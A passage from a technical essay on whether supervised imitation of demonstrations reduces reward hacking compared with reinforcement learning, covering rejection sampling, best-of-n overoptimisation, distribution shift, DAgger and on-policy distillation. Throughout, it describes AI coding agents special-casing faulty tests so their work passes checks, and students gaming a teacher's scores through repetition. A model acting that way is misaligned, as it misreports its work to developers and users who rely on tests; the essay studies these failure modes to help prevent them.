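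3. The second program is longer by some number of bits $\Delta$, enough to describe the reward, the event and the target level of reward. It therefore starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
4. The data can't separate the two, since they have agreed about everything so far, and the imitator has to keep that much weight on the second one.
5. When the event occurs, a reinforcement learning agent can switch to pursuing the reward at a total KL cost of about $\Delta$ bits.

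If the event and the reward are simple to describe, $\Delta$ is small. More demonstrations help only by using up the simple events, and the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The conclusion holds even if the demonstrators would never behave this way. Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence, which at least gives a large penalty to a policy that often does what the imitator almost never does. Simpler measures may give such a policy only a tiny penalty.

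The theorem shows that such policies exist within a modest KL allowance, but not whether training would find them. It also assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which no real model is. Cohen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a real model, with a KL penalty towards the predictive base model Mixtral-8x7B, and report that the policy exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They write, "The result is not catastrophic, but it is bad." The theorem relies partly on near-optimal policies being simple, but they add that the experiment would have come out the same even if this were not true in practice.

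Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has part of this problem. Selection can multiply an attempt's probability by at most $1/a$, but this limit is relative to the probabilities of the model that writes the attempts, not those of the people that model once imitated. Selection can therefore amplify the 1% of the imitator's programs that are special-cased.

### How a small share of exploits can grow

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 coding tasks and exploits the tests in 2% of them. The rule accepts 90% of the exploits, because exploits are written to pass the tests, but only 30% of honest attempts, because these often contain bugs. It therefore accepts 18 of the 20 exploits and 294 of the 980 honest attempts, so exploits make up 5.8% of the 312 accepted examples.

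After training on these examples, the model exploits the tests in 5.8% of its attempts. Each round of selection multiplies the ratio of exploits to honest attempts by $0.9/0.3 = 3$.

| Round | Exploits among attempts | Attempts accepted | Attempts that are honest and accepted | Exploits among accepted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 31.2% | 29.4% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 33.5% | 28.3% | 15.5% |
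| 3 | 15.5% | 39.3% | 25.3% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 51.3% | 19.3% | 62.3% |

A model trained on the fourth set would exploit the tests in 62.3% of its attempts, and the rule would accept 67.4% of all its attempts. A developer who tracked only the acceptance rate would see it more than double, from 31.2%. But if every accepted honest program is correct, the share of attempts that solve the task would have fallen from 29.4% to 11.3%. SFT on accepted examples would therefore have caused overoptimisation on its own.

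The example depends on the acceptance rates staying at 90% for exploits and 30% for honest attempts. They stay constant if the model learns the mix of strategies in its examples but doesn't learn which honest attempts succeed. That could be roughly right when each round brings new tasks, because remembering last round's correct programs helps little, while a general habit of exploiting tests carries over. It would be wrong for a model that was quickly learning to program better. If the first round raised the acceptance rate of honest attempts from 30% to 60%, exploits would make up 8.4% of the second set instead of 15.5%. If it raised the rate to 90%, their share would stop growing.

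The second round changes nothing in the exact case derived earlier, where the policy exactly reproduces the accepted outputs for each prompt and the rule always gives the same verdict on the same output. The rule accepts everything the policy now produces, so exploits stay at 5.8%. Their share can grow over several rounds only if the model generalises imperfectly from its examples, or if the rule becomes stricter or varies in its verdicts.

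Under the constant-rates assumption, repeated selection has the same form as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If $\alpha(y)$ is the probability that the rule accepts an attempt of type $y$, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\alpha(y)^k = \pi_0(y)\,e^{k \log \alpha(y)}$$

This matches the KL-penalised optimum, $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ after rescaling, when the reward is $\log \alpha(y)$ and $\beta$ is $1/k$. Here $k$ is the number of rounds, so four rounds correspond to $\beta = 0.25$, and each further round weakens the penalty. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training web-browsing agents, notes that developers using these methods apply the divergence penalty only implicitly, by limiting the number of rounds. It also reports that the methods tend to perform worse than standard reinforcement learning on text generation, particularly reasoning. Some of their apparent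 resistance to reward hacking may therefore come from optimising less.

Developers can slow the growth of exploits by changing what each round starts from and trains on. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, restarts every round of SFT from the same base model and adds the new verified examples to the old ones to avoid drift. Suppose the coding developer did this with equal numbers of accepted examples per round, still collecting each round's attempts from the latest model. Pooling new examples with the cleaner early ones would hold exploits to 20.9% of the training data after four rounds, compared with 62.3% without pooling. That is still ten times the original rate, because restarting from the base model does not remove exploits from the data.

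### A fixed set from outside the model

The lower bound also applies to demonstrations that don't come from the model being trained. Qin and Springenberg allow the attempts to come from people or from a pretrained model, so in their sense all SFT on filtered data is reinforcement learning. That description doesn't separate training on outside demonstrations from training on the model's own attempts, and whether exploits can compound depends on that difference.

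*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT as the special case in which every example has a reward of 1 and the data comes from a fixed source independent of the model. If contractors wrote the 1,000 attempts in the example, with the same 2% of exploits and the same acceptance rates, exploits would again make up 5.8% of the accepted set. A perfect imitator would match that rate, and there is no reason to expect further training on the same set to raise it, because the acceptance rule is applied only once. The share of exploits therefore has a ceiling that developers can measure by inspecting the data.

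The ceiling depends on using the plain SFT loss. Qin and Springenberg use their analysis to propose a variant, importance-weighted SFT, which gives an accepted example more weight if a recent copy of the policy assigns it a higher probability than the original source did. They report that it beats standard SFT on the same data, scoring 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* proves that another reweighting method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, also gives a tighter bound on the reinforcement learning objective than standard SFT.

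A tighter bound brings training closer to maximising the reward, which helps only to the extent that the reward is sound. Qin and Springenberg illustrate their method with a choice between two levers, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. If the original data pull each lever equally often, plain SFT on the successes learns to pull the better lever two-thirds of the time, whereas a reward-maximiser always pulls it. If the better lever were instead an exploit that passes 90% of the time, moving closer to the reward-maximiser would be harmful. After a first pass of plain SFT, each update of the weights acts like another round of selection. Under the same constant-rates assumption, the exploit share could then climb from 5.8% to 15.5% and beyond without any new attempts. Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth the weights to keep training stable, which would also restrain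 this growth.

### Best-of-n selection and the overoptimisation curves

Developers often replace a fixed cut-off with a contest, in which the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. In such best-of-$n$ selection no answer can become more than $n$ times as probable, and the KL divergence from the original model has a simple formula:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

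This is 0.64 for 4 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. It grows slowly because each doubling of $n$ adds at most about 0.69.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the first careful measurements of what happens to true quality under this kind of selection. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the true reward, which they called the gold score. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted well:

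$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the result is no better than the original model. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$ and found that the prediction held.

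Selection can therefore overoptimise a reward model even without reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues picked the best answers but didn't train a model to copy them. A model that copied them perfectly, though, would have the same output distribution and the same gold score.

Gao and colleagues also compared the two methods, which bears on whether selection leads to less reward hacking than reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning had improved less and overoptimised less than best-of-$n$, because it needs far more divergence for the same gain. They therefore warn against comparing methods by KL divergence. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold score. Nothing in these results favours selection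 at equal true quality, although the gold score was itself a model and the experiment did not count exploits.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. The penalty didn't improve the gold score reached at any given KL divergence, though they caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

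Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If quality has three times the variance of the noise, three-quarters of any gain in the proxy is a gain in quality. Quality therefore rises more slowly than the proxy, but it doesn't fall. A falling gold score requires something else, such as outputs that score well because they exploit a flaw in the proxy.

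*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. Using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, it found that the overoptimisation curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the decline in quality. These methods are not pure imitation, because they also learn from rejected answers, but the results show that removing the separate reward model is not enough to prevent overoptimisation.

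Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL allowance. They proved this for a simplified model, in which the task amounts to picking the best of many normally distributed values from noisy comparisons. They then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-$n$ and for another way of optimising the policy.

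The attainable gain grows slowly with extra data because it depends on $\log M$. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million only doubles $\log M$, from 9.2 to 18.4, which raises the attainable gain by about 41%. Optimising beyond what the data support brings no further gain and risks a decline. A developer who keeps selecting more strictly with the same reward model, or keeps adding rounds, will eventually pass that point.

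### When selection makes misbehaviour more common

In the compounding example, exploits spread because the rule accepted them more often than honest attempts. For a yes-or-no rule this is the whole condition. By Bayes' rule, one round multiplies the share of misbehaving outputs by

$$\frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{misbehaves})}{P(\text{accepted})}$$

which is $0.9/0.312 \approx 2.9$ in the first round. The share rises if the rule favours misbehaviour and falls if it disfavours it, whatever the developers intended. The same goes for human reviewers whose biases lead them to approve a persuasive wrong answer more readily than a hesitant right one.

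Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove a version for best-of-$k$ selection. They study methods that train a model on its own outputs, chosen for instance by the model's confidence in them or by a judge's score. Let $M(y)$ be 1 if output $y$ misbehaves and 0 otherwise, let $S(y)$ be its score, and define

$$\eta(s) = P\big(M(Y) = 1 \mid S(Y) = s\big)$$

as the probability of misbehaviour among outputs that score $s$. The model draws $k$ independent outputs for a prompt, and the one with the highest score, $Y^\star$, goes into the training data, with ties broken at random. Their Proposition 3.2 states that if $\eta$ never decreases as the score rises, then

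$$P\big(M(Y^\star) = 1\big) \ge P\big(M(Y) = 1\big)$$

and the left-hand side never decreases as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never increases with the score, the inequality reverses, and a larger $k$ suppresses misbehaviour more strongly.

The proof starts from the fact that the highest of $k$ scores tends to be higher when $k$ is larger. The chance that the selected output misbehaves is the average of $\eta$ at that highest score, so if $\eta$ rises with the score, the chance rises with $k$.

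In the faulty `is_prime` task, the honest program scores 0.8 and never misbehaves, while the special-cased program scores 1.0 and always does, so $\eta$ rises from 0 to 1. If the model writes the special-cased program 1% of the time, selection picks it with probability $1 - 0.99^k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts contains it. The share of exploits therefore grows gradually with sampling, from 3.9% for 4 attempts to 14.9% for 16 and 47.4% for 64.

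The proposition does not cover scores that fall between its two conditions. In those cases, selection can reduce misbehaviour at one value of $k$ and increase it at another. Suppose 10% of a model's programs cheat so crudely that a reward model gives them the lowest score, 1% cheat subtly and receive the highest, and the rest are honest and score in between. Before selection, the misbehaviour rate is 11%. With 2 attempts per prompt it falls to 3%, because selection discards nearly all the crude cheats. With 16 attempts it rises to 14.9%, almost all of it subtle. A developer who ran a pilot with a small $k$ would conclude that selection makes the model more honest.

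Africa and Mani recommend using the proposition as a diagnostic. Before training, a developer can score a sample of outputs, check which ones misbehave and see whether the rate of misbehaviour rises with the score. If the rate is flat, selection by that score should have little effect on misbehaviour, and any large change after training must come from something else, such as the shift in the data when a model trains on its own outputs. Most of the changes in their own experiments were of this kind. The check requires recognising misbehaviour without relying on the score, which is hardest for the subtle exploits that score highest.

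## Imitation in situations the demonstrations do not cover

A policy trained on a fixed set of examples will meet situations that none of them covers, even if every exploit has been removed from the set. It may encounter an unfamiliar kind of bug, for example. The policy also creates new situations itself, because on a long task each action changes what it sees next. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in training and those the policy meets in use.

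### How one mistake leads to others

A coding agent works on a program over many turns by reading files, editing them and running tests. Suppose its demonstrators nearly always edit the right file first. If the agent edits the wrong file at turn 5, then at turn 6 it faces a half-broken project and a test report that no demonstrator saw. SFT trained the agent on turn 6 only in cases where turn 5 was correct, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which would take it further from the demonstrations.

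Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound in a simple form. A task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and $J$ is now the expected total cost, so lower is better. In the situations that the demonstrator $\pi^*$ visits, the imitator $\pi$ chooses a different action with average probability $\epsilon$. Then

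$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, the argument is short:

1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability of a different action at step $t$, in the situations that the demonstrator reaches at that step. These probabilities average $\epsilon$, so they add up to $T\epsilon$.
2. The imitator stays in the demonstrator's situations until its first different action. The probability that this happens at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$.
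3. From then on, the imitator might fail at every remaining step while the demonstrator would have failed at none. The extra cost is at most $T$.
4. Multiplying each $\epsilon_t$ by $T$ and adding up gives $T^2\epsilon$.

With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100. No run of 100 steps can lose more reward than that, so the bound is vacuous. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this limit in its bound on lost reward, which is the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\epsilon$.

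The actual outlook is better. If the imitator has an independent 1% chance of erring at each of 100 steps, it has a $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ chance of finishing without a mistake. Even if it fails on every step from its first mistake onwards, it fails on about 37 of the 100 steps on average. The two numbers match because the number of steps equals one divided by the error rate. If it recovers immediately from every mistake, it fails on only one step on average.

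Quadratic growth does occur in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor has error rate $\epsilon$ when it sees the correct previous output, but makes

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

mistakes on average when it sees its own. With the same 1% and 100 steps, this is 28.7 mistakes instead of one. The formula fits a sequence of two symbols in which each output should repeat the last, so that one slip makes everything afterwards wrong until a second slip reverses it.

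Ross and colleagues also show that if the demonstrator could always limit the damage from one wrong action to $u$, the extra damage from imitation grows only linearly with the number of steps $T$. It is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the imitator's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. The SFT loss doesn't measure this error rate, but developers can reduce it by collecting corrections on the model's own attempts.

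A wrong edit that leads to another wrong edit is an ordinary error, but it can lead to an exploit by leaving the agent stuck. Skilled demonstrators who rarely get stuck provide few examples of what an honest programmer does in that situation. The agent may report failure or special-case a test, depending on what it learned in pretraining and how it generalises from other examples.

### When the dependence on length disappears

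The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues started instead from the number of demonstrations, in a 2024 result on which Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, build. Suppose that training chooses from a finite set of policies $\Pi$ and finds the one with the lowest SFT loss on $n$ complete demonstrations. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

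$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the set. The Hellinger distance $D_H$ measures how far apart the imitator and the demonstrator are in their probabilities of whole runs. For any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the imitator's average is at most $D_H$ below the demonstrator's.

With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, $D_H$ is at most 0.058, so the imitator loses at most 5.8 percentage points of quality, however many steps the task has. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, a tighter version of the result limits the loss to 1.4 points.

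The length drops out only under these assumptions:

- $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's exact policy.
- The logarithm of $|\Pi|$ doesn't grow with length. This is plausible if the same parameters choose every action, as in a language model, but not if each step has its own separate policy.
- The total reward for a run has a fixed range, as with a single pass or fail at the end. If every step can earn a point, the possible loss grows with length.
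- The demonstrations are independent, and the policy later works on tasks drawn from the same distribution.

This is consistent with the earlier example, in which an imitator with a 1% error rate per step has a 63% chance of departing from its demonstrator at least once in 100 steps, and is almost certain to do so in 1,000. That example keeps the error rate fixed. Under the assumptions above, the error rate per step falls as demonstrations get longer, because every extra step gives more data about the same parameters.

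If quality is scored as 1 for a run without an exploit and 0 for a run with one, the imitator's rate of exploits is at most $D_H$ above the demonstrators'. This bound supports the safety of copying honest examples, but it can be too loose to rule out frequent exploitation when opportunities are rare. If faulty tests occur in 1% of tasks, a margin of 1.4 percentage points would allow the imitator to exploit all of them.

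A million policies is also very few for a language model. Counting each setting of 7 billion 16-bit parameters as a separate policy makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 78 billion, and the guarantee would then need more than 150 billion demonstrations to rule anything out. More refined ways of counting give smaller numbers, but the 5.8 points are still not an estimate for a real language model.

The first assumption is doubtful too. Rohatgi and colleagues give the example of a student model too weak to represent its teacher's behaviour exactly, and show that dependence on length can then return. In some problems, the best available policy has a squared distance of only $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, but SFT finds one whose squared distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 T$ until it levels off at a constant. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001, the squared distance is, constants aside, about 0.01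 after 100 tokens and 1 after 10,000.

Changing the loss helps only to a limited extent. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that sums a loss over tokens or steps has this linear growth in the worst case, even if it uses corrections from an expert. Another method avoids the growth in principle but requires too much computation to be practical. For a simplified class of language models, they show under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better. These are worst-case results, so they don't predict how quickly a particular coding agent will drift.

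### Drift in language-model agents

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured this drift in agents that fix software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns. Their two student models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had learned by imitating a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On ten problems, they ran each model 50 times, converted its history after every turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, and calculated the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then kept rising. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close together.

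Compounding error would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Each history includes all the earlier turns, so a difference at turn 15 still affects the measurement at turn 40 even if the agent has recovered. Two agents can also fix the same bug in different ways, so distance from the expert isn't necessarily a failure.

Lauffer and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify failed attempts. After they trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 3,000 more expert runs, half of the failures in which it submitted no fix came from getting stuck in loops. About 60% of the failures in which it did submit one were wrong solutions. These are plain errors, but the categories didn't include special-casing, and an exploit that passed the benchmark's tests would have counted as a success.

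*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) isolates one way that mistakes can multiply. It tests models on looking up numbers and keeping a running sum, which requires no planning. According to a summary of the results in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), accuracy per step fell over time, and errors already in the model's context caused further errors. This happened in models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but not when they reasoned before each answer.

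In another test, limiting the context to the most recent turns improved performance significantly, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on older information. Asking the model to check its own work didn't fully solve the problem. The difficulty of each step matters as well as the number of steps. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that a written counter the model increased by one stayed accurate where the running sum failed. These tests used finished models rather than models trained only on demonstrations, so they show that errors can compound but not that SFT is the cause.

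A single early mistake can cause a whole run to fail, so *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) and Lauffer and colleagues add expert guidance on situations the student itself reaches.

### Mistaking an effect for a cause

Giving an imitator more information can make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that learns to drive from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict much of the braking in the recordings from the light. When the network itself is driving and a pedestrian appears, the light is off, so it doesn't brake. A second network that cannot see the dashboard also has a low training loss, but it drives well because it had to learn from the pedestrian instead.

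"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced this problem in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. Imitators given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or failed completely. In Pong, adding it lowered the loss on demonstrations kept out of training but also lowered the score in play.

de Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network saw where its own car had been, while the other didn't:

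| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out demonstrations (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that predicted the demonstrations more accurately drove worse. The experiment is weaker evidence than the tests with added actions, because collision counts varied widely between runs and it didn't isolate the cause of the worse driving. Still, a developer who chose between the two networks by held-out loss would have picked the one that drove worse.

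For a coding agent, a report that every test has passed could act like the brake light, because it usually appears just as honest programmers stop editing. If a test were faulty, an agent that had learned to stop only when it saw such a report would keep editing until it special-cased that test, which is reward hacking. The car's failure to brake for a pedestrian is an ordinary error, because it doesn't help the car pass any check.

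Learned rewards can also rely on the wrong features. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from human comparisons did so even with large numbers of comparisons. Reinforcement learning on such a reward would push the policy to produce more of those features, whereas an imitator that relied on them might only react to them.

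De Haan and colleagues propose training a policy that can act on any subset of its inputs, then searching for the subset that determines the expert's decisions. They can search by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or, if no expert is available, by running the policies and favouring the subsets that earn more reward. The second method reintroduces a score, so it could favour a subset that leads to an exploit.

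### When demonstrators know more than the model

Demonstrators can also have information that the model lacks. Suppose a test sometimes contradicts the written specification. In half of these cases, the client has privately asked for the exception, and in the other half, the test is wrong. The programmers read the client's messages, so they write the exception only when the client wants it and never exploit a faulty test.

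If the training data omits those messages, even the best imitator can only match the overall frequencies, so it writes the exception half the time, whatever the client wants. In a quarter of all such cases, it special-cases a test that is wrong, which no demonstrator ever did. The guarantee from Foster and colleagues doesn't apply here, because it covers measures of quality that depend only on the prompt and the output, and quality here also depends on the missing message.

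*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes what can happen next. The imitator's own output becomes part of the text from which it predicts its next action. In the demonstrations, an exception in the code was reliable evidence that the client had asked for it. When the imitator wrote the exception by chance, it is no evidence at all:

$$P(\text{client asked} \mid \text{exception}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{client asked} \mid do(\text{exception})) = 0.5$$

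The symbol $do$ marks an action that the model chose itself. Ordinary next-token prediction uses the first probability, so the imitator continues as if the client had asked, and might comment on the client's request. *Shaking the foundations* calls such a mistake a delusion.

The paper proposes treating the model's actions as interventions, so that the model learns about the task only from their effects. This requires knowledge of the causal structure, or training signals that show the right action in the situations the model reaches. The paper also notes that delusions require a hidden factor that influences both actions and observations, and that they might not be much of a problem in many domains. This kind of delusion would be unlikely in a coding task that states all its requirements.

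Factual questions create a similar gap when a demonstrator knows an answer and the model doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know encourages it to invent answers. This could happen even if every demonstration is true. Suppose demonstrators answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and admit they don't know the other ten. If the model knows only 40 of those 90 answers, the other 50 train it to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer.

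That leaves 60 questions that the model can't answer, and the demonstrators answered 50 of them. If the model can't tell which 50, it gets the lowest loss on new questions of this kind by answering 83% of the time and admitting ignorance the other 17%. It would then invent answers to about 50 of every 100 questions, though some might be right by chance. Replacing those 50 answers in the demonstrations with admissions of ignorance would no longer train the model to invent answers, but developers would first have to find out what the model knows.

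A model that invents answers in this way is making an ordinary error, because it is not rewarded for sounding knowledgeable. This becomes reward hacking if a reviewer or reward model approves confident answers without checking them and the model learns to produce them because they are approved.

### Whether exploits or plain errors do more harm

The harm depends on how often each failure occurs and whether anyone notices it. An agent stuck in a loop delivers nothing, so its user knows it has failed. A program that special-cases its tests passes them and might stay in use for months. Plain errors, such as an invented date that looks real, can be just as hard to notice.

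The best model that Lauffer and colleagues trained left 60% of the benchmark's bugs unfixed. Suppose each failure wastes one hour of work and each unnoticed exploit wastes 20. Over 100 tasks, the failures would waste 60 hours, so exploits would do more harm only if there were more than three. If each exploit wasted 200 hours, the threshold would fall to three per 1,000 tasks. For an agent this unreliable, ordinary failures probably do more harm in total, even though a single exploit is probably worse than a single failure. As agents fail less often, exploits will account for a larger share of the harm unless they become rarer too.

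The same acceptance rule can let both kinds of failure into the training data. Lauffer and colleagues found runs that passed all their tests even though the agent spent many turns repeating itself. A developer who looked only for exploits would have kept these runs. Removing them, which cut 3.6% of the larger model's training examples, raised that model's success rate from 36.4% to 40%. For the smaller model, on a different version of the benchmark, removing 8.5% of the examples raised the rate from 11% to 17%.

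### Tasks beyond the demonstrators

Imitation gives the least guidance on tasks that the demonstrators can't do. If nobody can solve a problem, the training set contains no accepted solution to it. The loss would stay the same if only the policy's answers to that problem changed, whether they got better or worse. Developers could include failed attempts, but SFT would make those failures more likely. Even the guarantee from Foster and colleagues is only that the imitator will be nearly as good as its demonstrators.

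Filtering shifts the examples further towards easy tasks. When Lauffer and colleagues collected runs that a student began and Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished, 62.3% succeeded on one set of 2,308 problems, but only 12% on another set of 2,476. If each problem were attempted once at these rates and only successful runs were accepted, the harder set would supply 17% of the accepted examples, despite containing 52% of the problems.

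A policy may still solve harder problems by combining skills learned from easier ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) bounds the error in this kind of transfer by the error on single steps multiplied by a coverage factor, which measures how well the training situations match those in the longer task. If the training situations match the average mix in a task of $T$ steps, the factor is $T$. A 1% error rate per step then gives a bound of 1 for 100 steps, which again allows the policy to fail every time. The paper proves that if one mistake can make the correct final answer unreachable, any bound of this kind must depend on the task's length, even for a simple chain of steps.

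An imitator has no learned score to exploit on such tasks, but it also has no signal that would lead it to a correct answer. This limits the comparative claim. If imitation can't achieve the same improvement in true quality, its lower rate of exploits doesn't show that it would be a safer way to achieve that improvement.

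## Methods that compare the model's own outputs with demonstrations

The usual way to address distribution shift is to let the policy generate outputs during training and correct them. A fixed set of demonstrations doesn't include evaluations of these new outputs, so the evaluations have to come from another source, such as an expert, a teacher model's probabilities, a similarity measure, or a classifier trained on the demonstrations. From first to last, these options increasingly reintroduce a score, which SFT doesn't use.

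### Asking an expert what to do next

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in the paper that also gives the $T^2\epsilon$ bound. DAgger keeps the SFT loss but changes where the examples come from:

1. The current policy works on a task.
2. An expert looks at each situation that the policy reached and names the right action there.
3. Developers add these pairs to all the earlier ones and train the policy on the whole collection.
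4. The new policy works on more tasks, and the cycle repeats.

The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a^*(s) \mid s)\big]$$

where $d$ is the distribution of situations that the policies so far have reached and $a^*(s)$ is the expert's action in situation $s$. When the coding agent edits the wrong file at turn 5, for example, the expert labels turn 6 with "undo the edit", and training makes that action more probable in that situation.

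This update is not multiplied by a score. It also treats the situations the policy reached as fixed, so it does not reinforce steering towards situations where the expert is easy to copy, such as a project with its difficult part deleted. Developers could reintroduce that incentive by selecting the version of the policy that agrees most often with the expert in the situations that version reaches.

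An exploit can still come from the expert. In DAgger, the expert labels situations that careful demonstrators would have avoided, such as a half-broken project where one test keeps failing. If the expert special-cases the test there, the agent learns to do the same. DAgger also takes a lot of work, because the expert has to respond to each new version of the policy. Lauffer and colleagues made this easier by using a stronger model as the expert, but they didn't count exploits.

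### Matching a teacher's probabilities

An expert that is itself a language model can give a probability to every possible next token. On-policy distillation uses these probabilities to train a student model on its own answers. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) describes two versions. Forward-KL distillation draws a token from the teacher at each point in the student's answer and trains the student towards it, much as DAgger does. In reverse-KL distillation, the teacher instead evaluates the tokens that the student chose, and training lowers

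$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Suppose the student writes the line about 7 in `is_prime`, having given it a probability of 0.5. If the teacher gives that line 0.001, the line scores $\log(0.001/0.5) \approx -6.2$ and becomes less probable. If the teacher gives it 0.9, it scores about $+0.6$ and becomes more probable.

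The reverse-KL version is therefore a form of reinforcement learning, with the log-ratio of the two probabilities as the reward. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) works out when that reward is sound. For a token $a$ in context $s$, it is enough that

$$\log \pi_T(a \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{A(s,a)}{\beta} - \log Z(s)$$

Here $A(s,a)$, the advantage, is how much better the student would end up doing after writing $a$ than it does on average from $s$. The term $\log Z(s)$ is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the update. A teacher that meets this condition pushes the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning on the true reward. Real teachers might not meet it, even if they are more capable than the student.

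*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested whether the teacher favoured the student's better answers. Before training, it ranked the student's answers by how much the teacher favoured them and split them into ten equal groups. In one setting, the groups that the teacher favoured more contained more correct answers, and no severe repetition appeared. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the pattern reversed. The teacher strongly favoured a few pathological answers, which were rare at first, and training made them more common until the student's performance collapsed. Two larger teachers from the same family produced a similar failure. Masking the pathological answers during training let the student recover, and starting from a student with cleaner outputs prevented the collapse.

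The student can also change the teacher's scores, because they depend on what the student has written so far. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) calls this "student-induced teacher hacking". Once a text has repeated the same phrase many times, any language model gives another repetition a high probability, so a student stuck in a loop makes nearly the same predictions as its teacher. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions in the student's text cut the KL divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. The student had almost matched the teacher on the measure that training tries to reduce, but its reasoning was no better.

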